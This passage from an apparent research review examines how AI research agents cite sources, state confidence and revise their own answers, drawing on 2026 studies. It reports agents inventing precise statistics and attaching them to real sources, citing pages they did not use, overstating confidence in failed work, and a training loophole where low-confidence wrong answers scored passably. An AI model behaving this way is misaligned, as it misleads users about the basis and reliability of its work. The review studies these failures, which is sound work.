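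| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Both models got worse, and more than half of GPT-5.4's total decline came in the first step, from 2 calls to 10. At every depth, at least 92% of links still opened and led to relevant pages, so a reader who checked only for those two things would not notice the decline.

Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, meaning that a model attaches facts to the wrong source more often when it has more sources to combine. That is plausible, but the experiment does not rule out another explanation. An agent that has read more may also write longer passages with more detailed claims. Longer passages under a single link would lose points through the rule about preceding sentences, even if the model attached facts to the wrong source no more often. The paper gives no counts or error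 ranges for this test either, so part of GPT-5.4's last drop, from 37% to 17%, may be due to chance.

Results from *ReportBench* are also evidence against a simple rule that less searching is better. Li and colleagues tested o3, the model behind OpenAI's deep research agent at the time, with an ordinary search tool and at most five tool calls. The pages it cited supported 31% of its cited statements, compared with 79% for the full agent. The full agent presumably searched far more, but it also had any extra training and software OpenAI had added to the model. How a system keeps track of its sources seems to matter at least as much as how many it reads.

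### Where in the pipeline the errors arise

Many deep research agents consist of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to the game of telephone. They examined Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, three open-source systems that held the top places on a public leaderboard in May 2026. The cited sources supported 59% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's final reports, 29% in MS-Agent's and 7% in TrajectoryKit's.

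To find out where things went wrong, they compared each agent's output only with the text that this agent had received. Suppose a researcher's notes contain the line "Rents rose 4% [A] and wages rose 2% [B]", followed by an uncited remark that rents will keep rising. The orchestrator can go wrong in four ways:

- It writes that rents rose 6%, which its input does not support. (This is a *hallucination*.)
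- It repeats the remark that rents will keep rising, which had no source to begin with.
- It writes that rents rose twice as fast as wages and gives no citation.
- It writes the same sentence and cites only A, although the comparison also needs B.

Only the first is a content error. In the last two cases, the sentence is correct and the system once had its source, but the reader can no longer fully trace the sentence back to it.

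Agents that condensed one document at a time had faults in 1% to 15% of their sampled outputs, depending on the system. In AI-Q, the rate was 62% for the step that summarises all the results of a search together and 71% for the researcher, which combines several documents into notes. These results are better evidence for the overload explanation than the search-depth test, because the number of documents per step varies within one system. However, the agents run on different models, and Hirsch and colleagues caution that the weaker models may explain some of the pattern.

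A backward trace of the errors in AI-Q's final reports attributed 84.7% to the orchestrator, even though the orchestrator erred in only 31% of its own sampled sentences. One reason is that the orchestrator writes the report, while much of what a researcher writes never reaches it. The method also raises the orchestrator's share because it starts from the finished report and stops at the first fault. If the orchestrator dropped a citation to a note that was already false, only the orchestrator is blamed. About 31% of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were lost or incomplete citations.

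TrajectoryKit, which uses one small model for every role, failed differently. Hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in its reports. Typically, the orchestrator invented a precise statistic and attached it to a real source. This is worse for a reader than a missing citation because the precision makes the claim look checked.

A language model did the classifying here too. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its verdicts matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

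Hirsch and colleagues then tried two small changes to AI-Q. In one, they gave the orchestrator short extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. In the other, they added a line to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70% without lowering the reports' scores on a standard quality measure. The standard errors were three to four percentage points, so the gain may be partly due to chance, but both changes are easy to make.

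### The right number from the wrong place

Searching a source for the number in a claim can be a poor substitute for judging whether the source supports the claim, as Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond fabrication*. They studied papers by AI agents that had run their own scientific experiments, so the sources were the agents' result files rather than web pages. In both cases, the reader has to check whether the source gives that number for the thing the sentence describes.

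Annotators labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand, of which 211 were results rather than settings. They found no proper support for 53 of the results. Six of these were missing from the agent's files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its own method, but the score came from the baseline. Another reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only match in the files was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

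A program that accepts any number it can find in the files would have passed between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because the files contain so many numbers. One reported result, 0.1000, occurs 24 times in its agent's files, and the best match is a configuration setting. To confirm this without human labels, Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers so that they were certainly wrong, and 88% still matched a number in the files.

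Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers and certifies the original only if it matches better than all ten. Annotators agreed with 78 of the checker's 85 certifications. But it certified only about half of the properly supported numbers in the sample, so a number it rejects is often fine.

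They also tried a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker. It accepted 95% of the properly supported numbers, but also 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong place. Most of the link audits also use language models as judges. Truncated pages and strict scoring make the support rates look too low, while a judge that accepts wrong attributions makes them look too high, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

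The study includes some of the newest models in any of these audits. Across 99 papers, the checker certified 76% of the numbers reported by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol. It certified between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents, including one based on Claude Opus 5.5. These are minimums because the checker misses many good numbers, but they suggest that agents differ widely in how traceable their results are.

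### Whether the agent used the page it cites

All the audits so far test only what Wallat and colleagues call correctness, which is whether the source supports the claim. To test whether a citation is also faithful, meaning that the document influenced the answer, researchers need an experiment that changes the documents.

In 2024, Wallat and colleagues ran an early audit of Command R+, a model that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. They had the model answer a question, took a short phrase that it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. If the model cites the document it took the fact from, the added phrase should make no difference. Among the answers that repeated the phrase, 12% cited the altered document when it was about something unrelated, 57% when it was relevant but the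 model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had already cited it for another statement.

The experiment covered one model and one set of questions, and had no comparison run without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with that comparison on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly answers that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cites the article on Ledger. After they add the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gives the same answer but cites that summary, although the Ledger article is still among its sources.

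This happened for about one cited sentence in seven on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, for 9% on a third, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The comparison run mattered most for documents that the model was already citing for something else. Khan and Bhuyan had selected these documents because the model cited them every time without the planting. After the planting, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the planted claim itself, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% is hard to interpret without a similar comparison.

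Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. The test would probably have caught a change of seven percentage points or more. The lack of improvement is not surprising, since a reward for the right answer does not depend on which document the model cites. But the agents worked from five fixed passages in this test and might behave differently when they run their own searches.

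Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a less damaging interpretation of these experiments. Once the phrase is in the cartoon summary, that passage contains some of the claim's words, and a model instructed to cite the passages may just be citing a place where those words appear. The citation would then be careless, but it would not show that the answer came from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid this problem by changing the fact. If the passages say that a bridge opened in 1932, they replace the year with, say, 1961 everywhere it appears and ask the question again. An answer of 1961 then shows that the model used the passages, and an answer of 1932 shows that it used its memory. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that gave one of the two values came from memory. The four largest models attached a citation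 to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same rate as for their answers from the passages.

The rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. For the 14-billion-parameter model, 8.5% of answers came from memory when the researchers shifted the year by two to five years, and 17.6% did when the shift was more than a century. A model may therefore have read the passage and rejected an absurd date, which is arguably good judgement, but it still should not cite the passage for a year that the passage does not contain. It is reassuring that at least 84% of the answers followed the passages even when the passages were wrong.

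Abbas and colleagues then tested whether standard software for checking support could identify the answers given from memory, and it did no better than guessing. Their explanation is that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer, so a check for agreement finds nothing wrong. This is sound for ordinary use, where the passage and the model's memory usually agree, but it does not explain the result of this experiment. The researchers had removed the true year from every passage, so a competent checker should have noticed that the cited passage gave a different year. The small checking model evidently missed a plain contradiction, so the result is better evidence about that checker than about support checks in general.

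Abbas and colleagues had more success by measuring how the model's probabilities for the disputed word changed when they removed the passages. The average AUROC was about 0.79, compared with 0.51 for the support checker. But this method mostly detects whether the model could already produce the fact without the passages, and a model that could do so can still have taken the fact from them. Flagging citations on this basis would have produced more false alarms than correct flags.

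### The case for links

Auditors can measure these failures only because the agents gave links. Links also let a reader check a single important claim. In a minute or two, the reader can open the page, look for the figure, and see whether the page supports the claim, regardless of how often the model's links fail on average. Without a link, the reader has to search for a source from scratch.

Developers can make this check easier. Onweller and colleagues mention Anthropic's citation feature for developers, which points to the exact characters in a source document. The reader then doesn't have to search a long page and can see at a glance if the cited passage lacks the claim.

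Citing fewer sources may help too. In Onweller and colleagues' audit, OpenAI's models produced the most citations, but only 39% to 59% of their claims were supported, compared with 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers suggest that selective citation works better than exhaustive citation. Li and colleagues found that Google's research agent cited about 32 references per report and OpenAI's about 10, yet the longer lists covered hardly any more of the literature that experts had cited on the same topics. Neither result shows that a given model would improve if it cited less, since the systems differ in many other ways, but together they show that a long list of references doesn't mean a report is well supported.

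A source link helps only if someone opens it, and few people regularly do. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, only 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original sources, compared with 19% for search engines, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. Those who do click can still be misled if the page is false. When Full Fact asked about a rumour concerning Prince William, one Gemini model added a false claim about King Charles and linked to fake news articles that supported it.

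## Experiments on confidence scores

Confidence scores are appealing because few readers open source links. If an agent marks one claim 60% and another 95%, readers can see which to check first. This only helps if the scores are informative, which researchers test in two ways, and scores can pass one test but fail the other. Researchers measure calibration, which is whether claims scored at 80% are right about 80% of the time, and they check whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

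### Four ways to get a score

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer. Developers combine these with the geometric mean described earlier or with the ordinary mean, as in *AB-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the ordinary mean is 0.65. Neither mean separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. If a model asked for the capital of Australia splits its probability between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", the score falls even though both answers state the same fact. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) gives harmless variation of this kind as a reason why token probabilities are a poor guide to uncertainty in reasoning.

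Models that reason in writing before they answer cause the opposite problem. Once the reasoning contains "therefore the answer should be C", the token C becomes very likely, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

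The other token-based method described earlier is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. This largely avoids the wording problem because the model only has to choose between two words.

Another method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and see how often the answers agree. The simplest score is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Suppose that out of ten samples, six are "Canberra", two are "The capital is Canberra" and two are "Sydney". A program that compares the text exactly reports 60% agreement, although eight answers mean the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, deals with this by grouping the samples by meaning. In its simplest form, it is

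H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of samples in each group. With groups of eight and two, H is 0.72 bits. Without the grouping it would be 1.37, which makes the model look much less certain than it is. If all ten samples agreed, H would be 0.

Agreement shows that a model is consistent, but an error it learned in training can turn up in all ten samples. The method also requires many more calls to the model when used with agents. Ten samples at each step of a twenty-step task take 200 calls instead of 20, and Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, rules the method out for interactive agents partly for this reason.

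The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100, where 100 means certain and 25 is the right score for a pure guess among four options. The method works with any model but relies on the model's ability to judge itself. The numbers also tend to be coarse. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five 91% of the time, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so 61% of the time.

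Many commercial models don't return token probabilities. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations, and for at most five candidate tokens at each position, down from 20 for GPT-4o. Seven of the nine models in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) returned none. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists commercial services and open-source servers that can return them. These accounts are compatible because access depends on the model, and anyone who runs an open model can read the probabilities directly. But users of commercial agents will usually see a stated number or nothing, and most of the experiments below use stated numbers.

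### Three measures and a ten-answer example

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. It states 90% confidence in five of its answers, and four of those are right. It states 60% confidence in the other five, and two of those are right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into bins with similar confidence, take the gap in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of all answers. Here there are two bins:

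ECE = 5/10 × |0.9 − 0.8| + 5/10 × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (4 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 2 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.225

Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. ECE is easier to interpret, but ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that it changes with the choice of bins.

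AUROC compares the confidence score of each right answer with that of each wrong answer. The six right and four wrong answers form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs and the same score in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71.

The table compares the example with two other ways of scoring the same ten answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
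|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for five answers, 60% for the others | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 80% for the same five, 40% for the others | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering the numbers to 80% and 40% makes them perfectly calibrated without changing the order of the answers. Giving every answer 60% is also perfectly calibrated, because six of the ten are right, but it doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check. An agent can therefore have a low ECE even if its scores reflect only how often it is right on average.

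### History: findings from 2022 to 2024

The early experiments tested models that companies have long since replaced. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could predict fairly well which questions they would answer correctly, and Lin and colleagues found that models could learn to express calibrated confidence in words. But Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that stated confidence was often too high, though less so in more capable models, according to a summary by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Other later studies found that training on human ratings distorted models' probabilities. According to Hsiao, the usual advice at the time was to prefer token probabilities to stated numbers.

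### How tools change an agent's confidence

These experiments mostly tested models without tools. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether tools make a model more or less confident in its mistakes. It compared three versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters. One version answered without tools, another had a tool and instructions for using it, and the third had also been trained to use the tool through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The paper averaged the stated confidence only on questions that all three versions got wrong, so that the comparison used the same questions.

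| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool with instructions | Tool with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Confidence in wrong answers rose with web search on both sets of general-knowledge questions, but fell with a code interpreter, which runs programs that the model writes, on all three sets of mathematics problems. Even with the code interpreter, the model's stated confidence was almost 90% on problems it got wrong.

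Xuan and colleagues attribute the contrast to the feedback the tools give. A faulty program often stops with an error message, which shows the model that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns something, relevant or not, and the results tend to share words with the question. The model may then treat having searched as a sign of diligence and similar wording as evidence.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the type of question changed along with the tool. Some of the contrast may come from the difference between trivia and mathematics. A stricter test would give agents the same questions and vary only whether the tool reports errors. At least for the trained version, the "web search" was a search of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The open web contains more unreliable pages, which could make the effect larger or smaller. All five rows come from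 one small model, and Xuan and colleagues write that they don't know how the pattern changes with scale.

The figures also cover only wrong answers, so they don't show that search made calibration worse overall. On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% for the trained version, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy across all questions probably shrank, even though the model became more confident in the answers it still got wrong.

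Larger models do seem to benefit from search overall. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten leading models forecast the outcomes of 150 prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. They tested each model at five dates in each market's life and compared its Brier score with that of the market price. Search improved every model's overall score, but worsened the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. The effect also varied widely by subject. On political questions, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, but with search its Brier score was 48% worse than the market's. Lee and colleagues give no error ranges, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

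Confidence scores also depend on when the developer asks for them. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had search agents state their confidence after the last search and again after writing the answer. In all four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, the earlier score was better calibrated, although the later one ranked the answers slightly better in some versions. Altering the model's internal activity at the earlier score shifted the later score much more than altering it at the answer itself. The later score therefore seems to be partly based on the earlier one, so asking twice does not give two independent estimates.

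### Coding agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied how agents judge the whole result of a long task. They used three leading models and 100 software problems, each requiring changes to about four files. After an agent had written a solution, a second agent built on the same model reviewed it and estimated the probability that it was correct. In a variant of the review, the researchers told the second agent to look for bugs first.

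| Model | Problems solved | Average estimate | ECE, ordinary review | ECE, bug search | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the ordinary review, the estimates were 34 to 55 percentage points too high and separated good solutions from bad ones little better than guessing would. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, so they lacked the error messages that Xuan and colleagues consider important. A reviewer that can run tests might do much better.

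Searching for bugs gave the best calibration of any review of finished work. One failed solution added a single line so that a library catalogue would return a new type of identifier. The ordinary reviewer found the line plausible and estimated an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find bugs noticed that another function would still drop the identifier, and estimated 25%.

However, the bug search lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by 11 points for good solutions and 12 points for bad ones. The estimates moved closer to the true average but did not distinguish bad solutions from good ones any better. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further for bad solutions than for good ones, as they should after a useful review, but with only 100 problems this could be due to chance.

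Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates before and during the work. An agent that had seen only the problem and the existing code ranked the outcomes slightly better than the ordinary reviewer for all three models, with AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64, though the differences could again be due to chance. The researchers suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the problem is. During the work, the estimates of GPT and Claude fell sharply. Claude's average dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. At some points these lower estimates gave a lower ECE than the bug search did, but the fall in confidence did not predict failure. Claude's estimates fell by an average of 46 points on problems it went on to solve and 38 on the others, and the fall in GPT's estimates had no clear relation to the outcome.

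### Why hard tasks produce the most overconfidence

The models in Kaddour and colleagues' study failed most of the problems, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard sets, such as logic problems from a law school entrance exam, and mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as school science.

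Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built a test that varies only difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and it estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability. The models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2% for a one-year margin, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a 20-year margin, where the true figure was 92.0%.

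Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect when it occurs in people. Michael and colleagues favour the explanation that confidence tracks difficulty only loosely, so accuracy falls faster than confidence as a task gets harder. This can happen without any general tendency to overstate confidence. Reasoning models' confidence tracked difficulty far better than that of chat models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037 against 0.150.

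Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found a similar pattern in agents that work through a computer's command line. Before starting a task, GLM-5.2, a strong open model, overestimated its chance of success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two models with 9 billion parameters did so by 22 to 41 points. GLM-5.2 solved well over half of the tasks, so it's not surprising that its gap was smaller than those in Kaddour and colleagues' study. A newer model that solves more of the same software problems would probably also have a smaller gap, but the gap would probably grow again on harder problems.

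A stated 90% is therefore less reliable on a difficult question than on an easy one, although readers are most likely to need the number for difficult questions.

### Scores from leading commercial models

On short questions, the best commercial models do reasonably well. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private so no model could have seen them in training. Some were impossible to answer without having been there, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model that guesses at random and states 25% confidence gets an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random-guessing baseline. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and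 fairly new model, had the worst score at 0.367.

The Brier score rewards right answers as well as good confidence scores, so a high rate of right answers explains some of this success. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right. Had it stated 82.7% confidence every time, its Brier score would have been about 0.143. Its actual score was 0.103, which is better, so it must have given higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones, on average.

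Some evidence also suggests that stated confidence has caught up with token probabilities. Hsiao compared the two on four GPT models that judged the quality of summaries. Scores based on stated confidence agreed more closely with human ratings in each newer generation, while agreement for scores based on token probabilities rose and fell. In the GPT-5 models, stated confidence also held up better on qualities that human experts disagreed about. This is useful because few companies still provide token probabilities, but Hsiao could compare the two only within one company's models.

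### Ranking, rescaling and training

An overconfident score may still rank answers correctly. If right answers tend to get 95% and wrong ones 85%, both numbers may be too high, but a reader who checks the 85% answers first will find errors sooner. Ranking also matters most for a rule that releases only claims scoring above a threshold, because the developer can set the threshold by testing different values.

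An agent's confidence scores need to be compared with a simpler measure before one can conclude that they rank well. In Matsnev's tests, an agent based on GPT-5.1 had an ECE between 0.24 and 0.66, so its scores were unusable as probabilities. On an online shopping task, combining its scores from every step gave an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.88, depending on the prompt. But the number of steps alone gave an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84, because failing agents tend to take more steps. On a set of simulated household tasks, the number of steps worked better than the agent's own confidence.

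Confidence scores that rank answers well are easy to calibrate. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the raw values behind the model's probabilities by a constant to make extreme probabilities more moderate. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* notes that this leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it can't fix a poor ranking. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, a similar correction reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, which is almost perfect calibration, but the corrected scores still hardly distinguished good solutions from bad ones.

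Improving the ranking takes training. Xuan and colleagues found a loophole in the obvious reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score. With a stated confidence of 0, a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also earns 0, so a model can do passably by giving bad answers with no confidence. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter model with this reward, its ECE on Natural Questions fell from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. They then changed the reward so that every right answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0. This raised accuracy slightly, from 43.1% to 45.5%, and AUROC from 0.60 to 0.70. ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303, which is still a large error.

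Xu and colleagues treat confidence as a bet, in which the model wins its stake if the answer is right and loses it if wrong. Stakes are limited to between 0.1 and 0.9. A model maximises this reward by betting 0.9 whenever it estimates that its answer is more likely right than wrong, and 0.1 otherwise, so it has no incentive to state 70% when its estimate is 70%. In their tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight sets of questions, training with bets still gave better scores than the usual reward for right answers alone.

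| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| The same model with temperature scaling | 0.151 | 0.538 |
| Reward with bets | 0.178 | 0.712 |

Judged by ECE alone, temperature scaling would be the best method in the table, although its scores rank answers barely better than guessing.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, looked more closely at what agents learn from such training. The agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation and stated at every step how likely it was to complete the task. It was rewarded during training according to the Brier score of these statements. ECE fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, depending on the variant. Much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts,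 and the agent's average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%.

The ranking also improved, though by less, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The trained agent had learned to recognise the tasks it usually fails, but when Hathidara compared several attempts at the same task, it was no better than before at telling which would succeed. In a second simulation, it gained some ability to tell attempts apart in the early steps. If the first result carries over to factual questions, a low score may reflect only how often the agent gets questions of that type wrong, rather than any problem it detected in this answer.

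All three groups trained open models with at most 14 billion parameters on tasks with short answers or a clear outcome. Xuan and colleagues caution that results may differ for long reports, where it is less clear what counts as correct.

### Why calibration does not identify the source

Suppose training succeeded completely. An agent answers a hundred questions, states 90% confidence for each, gets ninety right, and cites one page per answer. If someone then shuffles the citations so that each answer has a page meant for a different question, hardly any link will lead to a page that supports its claim. ECE, the Brier score and AUROC will stay exactly the same, because they are calculated only from the stated confidence and whether each answer is right.

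This matters even when no one shuffles anything. In the experiments with altered dates, the models that answered from memory and attached a citation anyway could have been well calibrated about their answers. When an answer cites three pages, the reader cannot tell from a score of 90% which page contains the figure, or whether the agent would have given the same answer without any of them.

Some developers measure the evidence separately. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) first select passages that are likely to come from the correct source, then estimate whether the answer is consistent with them. *AB-RAG* also scores the model's certainty, the answer's agreement with the evidence, and how clearly the search separated relevant passages from irrelevant ones, but it combines the three scores into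 one weighted sum. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1.0 for certainty, 0.5 for evidence and 0.6 for the search gets 0.7, and so does one that scores 0.5 for certainty, 1.0 for evidence and 0.6 for the search. A reader who sees only the total cannot tell whether the certainty or the evidence score was low.

One can also ask a model directly how likely a document is to support a text. Hsiao tested this on 2,700 examples with ten commercial models. With a plain prompt, the calibration error was between 8% and 18%. Hsiao reduced the error for every model, to between 3% and 14%, by warning the model that it had been overconfident in the past and telling it to argue first that the text was supported and then that it was not. The five newest models judged about 82% of cases correctly, giving supported and unsupported texts equal weight.

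Such a score does reflect how well a source supports a claim, but each score covers only one claim and one document. A report with 30 claims and four source pages for each would need 120 scores. The judge also has to accept the document's contents as true. Given the benefits agency's outdated page and the claim that the income limit is $2,000, it should answer "supported" with high confidence.

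## Experiments on models reviewing their own answers

Unlike a confidence score, self-critique can change the answer. This makes it potentially more useful than a score, but it also adds a risk that the model will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### How the loop works

In each round of self-critique, the surrounding software sends the question and the draft back to the model, which writes a critique and then a revised answer. The developer can set this process to run for a fixed number of rounds, until the model reports no more problems, or until an outside check, such as a test suite, passes. Some systems skip the critique and have the model write a new answer straight away, and some save the critique to the agent's memory for later tasks.

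In an experiment, the stopping rule can reveal whether an answer is correct. For example, the software may compare each attempt with an answer key and stop at the first correct one. The model then can't change a correct answer to a wrong one, so accuracy cannot fall. People who use an agent have no answer key, so they can't infer much from such a result about how well self-review will work for them.

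Researchers call self-correction *intrinsic* if the model reviews its answer without new information. In other reviews, the model receives outside information, such as a search result, a document or an error message from a program.

Early papers, including a 2023 paper on a method called Self-Refine, reported gains from intrinsic review. Two 2024 papers challenged those results. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that Huang and colleagues found models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and that Kamoi and colleagues argued in a survey that unfair comparisons had made self-correction look better than it was. Song (2026) adds in *Cross-Context Review* that the survey found no successful self-correction with feedback from prompted models, except on tasks exceptionally suited to it. Later experiments mostly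 support these findings and give a better idea of what the exceptions have in common.

### Repairs and damage

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted how many wrong answers 29 open models corrected and how many right answers they changed to wrong ones, since an average can hide these changes. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and correlation.

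If a is the share of answers that are right before the review, r the share of wrong answers repaired, and h the share of right answers spoiled, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Two of Zhang's cases show how much depends on a.

| | Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | Llama-3.1-70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the review | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers repaired | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled | 19.1% | 5.4% |
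| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model corrected the same share of its wrong answers as the smaller model and made a much smaller share of its right answers wrong, but its accuracy still fell because it had few wrong answers to correct. If r is the share of wrong answers that a review corrects and h is the share of right answers that it makes wrong, a review raises accuracy only if the share of first answers that are right is below r / (r + h), which is about 87% for this model.

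The smaller model's gain may have come mostly from review making up for a poor first attempt. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the same model scored 82% without any review on a sample from the same arithmetic set, so its first answers in Zhang's experiment were evidently much worse than it could manage.

The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five wordings on the reading questions with 11 models. Average accuracy fell with all five, though least with a neutral wording, and forceful instructions to switch answers led the models to change more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. In Kaddour and colleagues' coding study, an instruction to look for bugs improved calibration, but it could similarly reduce accuracy if the agent also acted on every objection it raised.

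One remedy is to review only some answers. Zhang trained a program to predict from the first answer whether a review would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, reviewing every answer cut accuracy from 81% to 72%, while reviewing selectively raised it to 86%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal questions, reviewing every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, while reviewing selectively left it at 56%. Zhang describes these results as exploratory.

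### A comparison with people

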